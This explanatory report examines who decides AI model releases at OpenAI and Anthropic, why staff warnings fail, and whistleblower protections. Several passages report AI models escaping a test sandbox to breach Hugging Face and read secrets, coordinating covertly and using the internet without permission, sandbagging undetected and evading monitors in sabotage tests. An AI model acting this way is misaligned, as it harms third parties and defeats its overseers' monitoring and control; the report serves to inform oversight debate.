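# Who should have a say in an AI lab's release decisions, and through what process

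## What is decided when an AI lab releases a model, and who has the final say?

A release decision is an AI lab's choice whether to deploy, restrict, delay or shelve a model it has trained. Leading labs such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) make these decisions several times a year, under safety policies that they wrote and can amend. California and the European Union now require large developers to assess severe risks and publish how they do it, but the company still decides whether to release a new model.

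OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model after hearing from an internal advisory group. Anthropic's chief executive decides jointly with a designated safety officer. How much power the advisers and the officer have depends on less conspicuous details: who appoints them, what happens when they disagree with the chief executive, and which steps between training and launch the rules cover.

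### From training to general release

In practice, a lab releases a model by giving a series of permissions. Each one brings the model into contact with more people and systems, and the lab can refuse it or attach conditions.

Even training a model needs permission, since the model can do damage before anyone outside the lab has used it. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the agents responsible were taking a test of hacking skill at the time. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reported evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The choices at this stage are to continue, continue at a smaller scale, pause, or build better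 isolation and monitoring first.

Next, the lab's own staff and systems use the model before any release. The lab decides which tasks and tools the model gets and how closely to watch it. Outsiders see little of this step, and there is no launch date to force a discussion of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that a model used heavily inside an AI company could manipulate how the company trains its next models and tamper with the evidence people use to judge those models' safety. OpenAI made internal use of its model Astra conditional on the result of a new test of whether the model behaves as intended, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

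Under limited access, the lab gives selected testers or customers the model, or abilities it withholds from everyone else. It can check their identities, cap their use and expand access in steps. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up, but the lab still has to decide what the model refuses, what the monitoring systems block, and whether to publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone can then copy and run. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall published weights, which is one reason the decision does not end at launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, publishing weights or letting customers train a model further can count as a new deployment that needs a new review.

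Astra went through nearly all of this in four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a lab's policy requires stronger safeguards, and Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.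 Two days later it made GPT-6 Astra generally available, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work.

The evidence on Astra was mixed. OpenAI had set traps in a simulated test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure when its assigned task was too hard. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra had become harder to monitor. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it did so without being detected, and it evaded the company's internal monitors in some sabotage tasks. OpenAI regarded these as results of adversarial testing, published them on launch day and released the model. That may well have been the right decision, but the results didn't settle it, and someone else could have looked at them and asked for another month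 before release.

### Four kinds of influence and two kinds of error

People can influence a release decision in different ways. Advice is a recommendation that the decision-maker may reject. A hold is a temporary stop that triggers further review and ends at a set time unless someone renews it. A veto is the power to stop a release without being overridden by the person responsible for the product. Escalation means taking an unresolved objection to a higher or more independent decision-maker.

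In practice, a hold requires the objector to come back with better evidence before time runs out, while a veto requires the people who want to release the model to persuade the objector, however long that takes. Escalation does not stop a release by itself, but it changes who hears the objection, which may matter more when the first person to hear it has a launch date to meet.

OpenAI already uses something close to a hold in its research work. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are to pause the activity, and they do not need an executive's permission to do so. The Preparedness Framework gives staff no comparable power to stop a release.

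Whoever decides on a release can make two kinds of error. They can release a model whose risk is unacceptable (a missed danger) or block one whose risk is acceptable (a false stop). On the same evidence, a lab that demands more certainty about safety will miss fewer dangers but block more models with acceptable risk. Only better evidence reduces both errors. An incident may reveal a missed danger, perhaps late, but a false stop is almost impossible to prove because people can see what they lost from the delay but not how the blocked model would have behaved.

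False stops have real drawbacks, so a lab shouldn't simply accept a great many of them, even to prevent what OpenAI calls "severe harm". OpenAI reserves that term for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It reported that its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research, and that monitoring alone adds roughly a fifth to the computing power used to run the monitored models. False stops also delay security teams that want a strong model to find and repair flaws. Anthropic goes further and argues that a pause can make the world less safe, because if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument has some force, but if every lab makes it about the others at the same time, none of them will stop.

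People other than the chief executive can influence the decision through five channels. Employees can petition their leadership, though they have no formal power over the outcome. A safety team, if given the power, can hold or veto a release based on its own assessment. A board of directors supervises the executives and can overrule or replace them. An ethics council is a standing panel that advises the company on moral and social questions. Outside reviewers test the model or check the lab's reasoning about it.

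### OpenAI: the advisory group and the executive

OpenAI's rules are in Appendix B of its framework, version dated 15 April 2025. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

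OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model and sends the results, in a Capabilities Report, to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders from different departments. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts. If safeguards are needed, the SAG then receives a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. Under the framework, it should keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

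All of this is advice. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership may also decide without the SAG taking part. The group has no ability to "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it, meaning to block a decision by prolonging the discussion. A request by the SAG for more tests therefore doesn't work as a hold, because leadership can go ahead while the question is still open.

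There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since one identifiable person answers for the outcome and a divided or slow committee cannot needlessly block a release by failing to decide. Leadership can also shut something down in an emergency without waiting for a meeting. The case would be stronger if the advisers did not depend on the person they advise. Leadership appoints the members of the SAG and its chair, and the chair settles whatever the group cannot agree on. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this provides both continuity and fresh perspectives, which is sensible enough, but it also means leadership can let an awkward member's term run out instead of dismissing them.

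The SAG does have the final say in one matter, which is whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear. This matters because a model outside the framework gets no review of this kind.

The board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports. The framework sets no waiting period between the chief executive's decision and the launch, so a model may already be released by the time the board reverses the decision. Any employee may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, and may report suspected violations of the policy through the company's procedure for raising concerns.

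The framework doesn't name the team that prepares the two reports for the SAG. Who does this work became a public dispute in the summer of 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The SAG's judgment can be no better than the reports it receives, so the size and independence of the team that writes them matter about as much as the formal powers in Appendix B.

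A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It sets a much lower threshold for what counts as severe, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it judged the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgment. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes. The document refers back to Appendix B for who decides on deployment.

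### Has OpenAI replaced its framework?

On 18 August 2026, during the Astra episode, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios reported that a rewrite was under way. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's publications since August are narrower. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI said that any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation before it continues. The company offered initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives an overview of protections in research, internal deployment and external deployment. As far as the public record shows, the decision rules of April 2025 still apply.

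This matters because the 2025 text did not yet specify safeguards for a model like Astra. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. If a model did reach that level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI paused part of its training and continued with smaller runs under stricter controls. Whether that counts as a halt depends on what "further development" means and when OpenAI considered its new standard specified. Either way, the company worked out what a Critical model requires in the same few weeks it was preparing to release one, and announced the result in blog posts.

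None of this shows that OpenAI missed a danger when it released the model. The company slowed down, at some expense, and "cannot rule out" is a cautious trigger because it puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is harmless. But in its posts of 18 August and 1 September, the company did not name the person who accepted the remaining risk or report what the SAG had recommended, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advisers and the executive agreed.

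### Anthropic: risk reports and the Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic instead organises its decisions around a risk report, a lab's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why it is going ahead. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models then in public use, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described, either by behaving in misaligned ways in high-stakes settings or by automating research.

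Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then criticise any weak methods or gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who together make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting development and deployment plans. The decision and the internal criticism are then sent to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects directors and has no financial stake in Anthropic. Staff objections therefore do reach people above the chief executive, but only after the decision is made.

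The RSO is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, receives reports of violations and settles questions of interpretation. If a decision needs approval from both the chief executive and the RSO, the RSO has something close to a veto, which nobody on OpenAI's SAG has. But Anthropic does not specify in the policy who appoints the RSO, for how long, who can remove the officer, or what happens if the chief executive says yes and the RSO says no. That veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer than if the officer had protected tenure.

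The two signatures are not enough when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in Anthropic's case for going ahead. Such an analysis argues that the lab's own models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models pose anyway. The board and the LTBT must then both explicitly approve the risk report. This safeguard is well placed, since competitive pressure makes that justification the most tempting one. OpenAI's framework sets conditions instead of requiring extra signatures. If a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Leadership decides whether those conditions hold, under the ordinary procedure.

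Anthropic does not publish a risk report with each new model, so many releases will fall between reports. When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a comparable jump in an internal model, it has 30 days to do so after recognising the added risk. But the drafting, criticism and double approval described above apply only to full reports. For a release between reports, the main safeguard in the policy is the RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions. In its next report, Anthropic must explain how it made any decisions on internal use since the last one and whether they still look reasonable. This review can help Anthropic learn, but it comes too late to prevent a bad decision.

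The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was stricter in form. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In effect, the company had agreed in advance when to stop, so nobody would have to win an argument for a pause at the time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with public goals, risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's pause does little if its rivals do not pause too.

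Two duties to delay remain, both in an appendix. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell. It may also pause in any other circumstances.

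Staff see more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, though the July revision slightly narrowed their access. Previously, all employees with regular clearance were to receive unredacted risk reports. Now at least 200 employees receive the full text and the rest receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic attributes the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Employees can report violations anonymously to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO, and the board hears about these reports every quarter. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) also announced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach the policy, without filing a report. None of these rights lets an employee hold a release.

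### The two sets of rules side by side

The table compares the OpenAI framework of April 2025 with the Anthropic policy of July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | The SAG, on the basis of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Internal subject experts, who draft the risk report; colleagues and usually some outsiders comment |
| Who appoints the assessors? | The chief executive or a delegate, for one-year terms | Not specified, for the experts or for the RSO |
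| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, with or without the SAG | The chief executive and the RSO; the board and the LTBT must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board | No express power of reversal; the board and the LTBT learn of the decision afterwards |
| What may staff see? | On request, a summary of test results and of the SAG's recommendation | The full risk report for at least 200 employees, a minimally redacted one for other regular-clearance staff |

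Each company is firmer in a different place. OpenAI reviews every deployment that falls under its framework and gives its board an explicit power to reverse, but its safety advisers can only advise. Anthropic puts a safety officer next to the chief executive at the moment of decision, and its board comes in later and, outside the marginal-risk case, without a defined role in the individual decision. (Directors have general powers over a company whatever its safety policy contains, so the empty cell in the table does not mean that Anthropic's board is powerless.)

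Both companies leave open what happens between an objection and a launch. An OpenAI adviser who believes a model is too dangerous can recommend against releasing it, and an Anthropic expert can write a critical comment. Neither document gives the objector a right to a few more days or to a board hearing before the release.

Other developers have their own rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared frontier developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they share an intention to set up internal and external oversight of the policy, which METR calls accountability, but it stresses that each policy takes a distinct approach. A developer can intend to have oversight without settling who appoints the overseers or whether they can stop a release, so the answers for OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be assumed to apply to Google DeepMind,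 Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

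## Why do warnings from staff fail to reach or move the people who decide?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules mostly describe what happens once an objection reaches the decision-maker. Before that, someone must notice the problem and raise it, and a manager must pass the concern upward. The decision-maker must then believe the warning and act on it. A warning can fail at any of these five steps, and outsiders can rarely tell which one, because the launch goes ahead in every case.

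If a warning had an 80% chance of getting past each of the five points, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of changing anything (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The 80% is made up, and the points aren't really independent. People who have watched managers ignore a colleague are less likely to speak up themselves, so a failure at the last point causes more failures at the second.

### Why people keep quiet

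Management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argue in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that employees usually stay silent more because of the organisation than because they are timid. In their account, silence starts with managers who dislike negative feedback and believe that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Such managers centralise decisions and create few ways for staff to raise criticism. Employees tell each other what happens to people who complain, and come to share the view that speaking up is pointless or dangerous.

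That paper is purely theoretical, but Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as negative or as a troublemaker. Some also thought that nothing would change. Forty interviews are weak evidence of how common silence is in general, but the two reasons need different remedies, because a law against retaliation may help employees who are afraid but not those who expect to be ignored.

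Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard Business School, defines psychological safety as a shared belief among team members that they can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety discussed errors and asked for help more often, and teams that did so tended to perform better.

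Her earlier study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), is more useful for anyone who runs a lab. Edmondson compared eight hospital units and expected the well-led ones to make fewer medication errors, but they had more errors on record. A colleague who did not know the error figures then visited the units and found that staff in those with high figures talked much more openly about mistakes. Edmondson concluded that these units were catching and reporting more errors, not making more. Her interpretation is plausible but not certain, because the study covered only eight units and had no complete count of errors. Hearing few safety concerns before a launch should therefore give a chief executive little comfort, since staff may have concerns they aren't raising.

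### The night before Challenger

Sometimes staff warn clearly and it still doesn't help. The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because the presidential commission led by William Rogers took testimony from nearly everyone involved and published its findings in 1986.

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Rubber stiffens in the cold and closes gaps more slowly. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast at the Florida launch site, Thiokol's engineers held a telephone conference with colleagues there and with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of the engineers who knew the seals best, explained the danger. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that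 NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight.

Marshall's managers did not accept the reasoning. They pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm flight, so the data did not show that cold was the cause. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

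Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol came back on the line with a recommendation to launch. When NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

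A contractor normally had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. During this call, as Lund and Boisjoly both told the commission, Thiokol's staff found that they had to prove it was not ready. They couldn't do that with the data they had. When the evidence is thin, whoever has the burden of proof usually loses, so deciding who has it largely decides the outcome.

The engineers also had better evidence than they showed. They and the managers argued only about the flights with seal damage, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. When the commission looked at all the flights, it found seal damage on all four launches below 65°F but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Nobody made this comparison on 27 January. Part of the failure at the fourth point, belief, therefore lay in how the engineers presented their case, and a safety researcher with one evening to persuade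 an executive could make the same mistake.

The warning also failed to reach the people who approved the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation and kept arguing after the call. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, considered the matter settled at their own level. They told Marshall's director about it the next morning, but he was not in the launch approval chain. Neither Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, nor Jesse Moore, who had the final say, knew that engineers had objected to launching in the cold, and neither did the crew. No one had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The commission judged it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

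The commission blamed Thiokol's management for reversing itself to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan instead traced the decision to what she calls the normalisation of deviance, in which people treat each departure from the standard as the new standard, and every step looks reasonable to those who take it. She found no managers who had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Engineers had first seen a damaged O-ring in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any such damage, but they analysed it, found a margin of safety and a backup seal, and accepted the risk. When the damage recurred, they compared it with what they had already accepted. From July 1985 the joint was formally a reason not to launch, but Mulloy waived that constraint for every later flight.

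In Vaughan's account, Boisjoly and his colleagues had to argue against years of signed analyses, some of them Thiokol's own. She blames the managers less than the commission did, and one can accept her history of the O-rings without agreeing that nobody was to blame for what happened on the phone call. But if she is right, a rule that any engineer's objection goes to the top with the recommendation would have helped more than replacing the managers, and would have required only one more phone call.

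### Do companies with more internal reports get into less trouble?

Boisjoly took his objection to his managers and to their customer. Many companies also let staff report problems to someone other than their boss, through a separate route such as a hotline or website. The largest body of evidence on these systems comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million employee reports from more than 1,000 companies listed on US stock exchanges. Welch explained in Security Magazine that the anonymised records came from NAVEX Global, the biggest seller of such systems.

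Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compared companies whose staff often used the internal reporting system with companies whose staff seldom did. They also looked at how much information the reports contained, how thoroughly and quickly management reviewed them, and what came of the reviews. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies with more reports faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and the sums involved were smaller. Stubben and Welch take this to mean that a high number of reports reflects management's effort to deal with problems early and doesn't necessarily mean that the company has more problems. This fits Edmondson's findings on hospital units fairly well.

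These findings don't show that collecting more reports helps a company avoid lawsuits. Companies weren't randomly assigned to have busy or quiet hotlines, and those with busy ones differ in other ways. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), the researchers say that heavier users are typically older and more profitable. Good management could well produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Statistical controls can account for profit and age, but hardly for whether managers are decent and competent. Internal reporting may also keep some complaints away from regulators and courts without solving the underlying problem. The sample also includes only customers who bought a reporting system from one vendor.

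The same article describes executives who said their goal was to have no reports. The researchers remark that this is easy to achieve if staff don't know about the reporting system or don't feel comfortable using it.

A reporting system can also do harm. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on what happens when a company punishes misconduct only mildly and hesitantly, as the paper says companies usually do. Besides the conclusion in its title, the paper warns that these systems may create a false impression of compliance. A laboratory game differs greatly from a real workplace, but the result makes sense because employees who file reports and see nothing happen will probably learn the lesson that Morrison and Milliken describe.

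AI labs face a further difficulty because these reporting systems usually handle a different kind of problem. Stubben and Welch's examples are reports of theft, harassment and financial manipulation. An investigator can find out whether someone stole money. But deciding whether a company is watching a new model closely enough requires a judgment about the future, on which competent people may disagree and which a compliance investigator may be unable to settle.

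### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face incident

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked other organisations. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to find out and that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents.

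At least three earlier signs had reached someone at OpenAI, and each failed at a different point.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents that were supposed to work separately leaving messages for one another on a message board, and agents using the internet without permission. The agents later brought down an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They repaired the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

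The second sign was an alarm that a security tool raised on 27 June about suspicious activity, which responders traced to the agents. The staff on call looked into it and decided that the test did not need to stop. Axios quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Vaughan's account may help to explain the decision. Agents often cheat in tests, mostly in harmless ways, so staff may have grown used to seeing them break rules. This explanation is a guess, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its procedures shaped the response.

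The third sign most resembles a classic ignored warning. Months before the incident, two employees wrote to top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them on 29 September, in an article that appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security protocols afterwards.

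That reply resembles Mulloy's question about April. This warning got further than the others, as the employees noticed the problem and told senior people without a middle manager's help. If the report is accurate, the executives gave the schedule as their reason for pressing on, and apparently did not claim that the monitoring was good enough. The emails are therefore fairly strong evidence that, at least on this occasion, the release date affected how much safety work OpenAI did beforehand.

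But the emails do not prove that the executives could have foreseen the Hugging Face incident. The employees warned about weak monitoring in general, and nothing in the report suggests that they predicted an attack on another company. The public also doesn't know how many other warnings the same executives received that spring, or how many of those came to nothing. After an accident, people look for the warning that fitted it, and they find the executives who ignored it more easily than those who rightly ignored ten others. The claim that no new protocols followed comes only from the two employees, who remain anonymous, and the newspaper does not name the executives either.

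Some evidence suggests that better monitoring might have stopped the attack. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reported in late October that it had replayed the events with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But OpenAI built these monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the replay probably overstates how well they would have worked. An alarm is also useful only if someone acts on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

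There is little detail on OpenAI's side of the story. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, company spokesman Drew Pusateri said OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster. The summary also cites unnamed employees who said that OpenAI's president and its head of information security make most everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, is not closely involved. If so, a warning could reach "top executives" without reaching Altman.

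Constantin reports that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, have since asked about the emails. Their letter of 29 October complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier inquiry, dated 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. Whoever drafted the reply may not have known of them, which would be another failure to pass a warning on, though less serious than leaving them out on purpose.

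### The three dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the three had done.

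The day before, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. The letter describes three different cases. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote elsewhere that OpenAI gave his way of communicating with METR as the reason, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human overseers. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to. She then opened a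 sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's model designs to the press. They also say the company never asked them about a rumoured allegation involving a board-level memo, so they had no chance to answer it.

According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI also reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Constantin notes that the researchers maintain they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

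The public evidence does not settle who is right. A lab has secrets worth protecting, including unrepaired security holes and the weights of models it considers dangerous, and safety staff can mishandle them like anyone else. Sending disappearing messages to an outsider would worry most employers, but such messages are common among people who care about security, and using them doesn't show what was written. OpenAI could be sincere about its reasons and still have applied rules it had never made clear. According to the letter, the company was writing its policies during the investigation.

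The effect on other staff depends less on who is right than on what they can learn from the case. Korbak and colleagues fear that if someone can be fired in October for conduct that seemed normal in September, everyone else at OpenAI will be "left guessing where the line is". Morrison and Milliken would predict something similar, because employees judge the danger of speaking by what they see happen to others, and they hear only part of the story. If OpenAI had named the rule and the breach, a cautious employee could have followed the rule and kept raising concerns. Since it did not, the safest course is to say less to everyone. Privacy may have kept the company from giving details about individuals, but it could have published the general rule for talking to outside evaluators, which is one of the things the three asked for.

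So far this chilling effect is only a fear. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff raised fewer concerns after October, and unraised concerns are hard to count. The three also have an interest in presenting their dismissal as a matter of principle. Still, they were among the few people whose job was to tell others about risks, and two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Their departure very likely had some effect on how freely others talk.

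### What protects a person who speaks

OpenAI and Anthropic offer some protection of their own through internal reporting procedures, which are useful to an employee who does not trust their manager. These procedures would have done little for the two employees who wrote about monitoring, since both reached the executives without using them.

Labs have also stopped using agreements not to criticise the company, which were effective at keeping people quiet. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign one, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the press reported on this in May 2024, OpenAI said it would drop the terms and released most former staff from them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covers the protest by former employees that followed in June. In July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which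 regulates US financial markets, to investigate the company's earlier non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Anthropic promised in its safety policy the same year that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. These changes matter most to people who have left. Current employees also need protection against dismissal, because they have a salary and future shares to lose.

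California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report either a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and inform their directors and officers every quarter.

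The law's protection is limited, however. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who discovers a risk by chance may not be covered. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Even if OpenAI fired Korbak solely for how he talked to METR, these provisions might not help him, although other employment law could. The two employees who emailed executives chose protected recipients, but they would have had to show reasonable cause to believe that poor monitoring posed a catastrophic risk or broke the law, at a time when the models had not yet attacked anyone.

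European rules go further in some respects. A 2019 directive on whistleblowers requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also go straight to the authorities, and they may go public if nobody takes appropriate action or if the danger is imminent. If an employer penalises someone who has made a report, it must prove that it had another reason. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to reports about breaches of the Act itself. The directive works through member states' laws, so it will help a researcher in Dublin more than one in San Francisco, where most release decisions are made.

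The US still has no federal law written for AI employees. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025, would prohibit employers from punishing people who report security vulnerabilities or violations involving AI. Its definition of a violation includes failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even where no other law forbids that failure. That definition would have suited the two OpenAI employees better than SB 53 does. In June 2025, the bill's main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, announced that 22 groups had written in support (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further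 action.

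## Should a safety team be able to stop a release?

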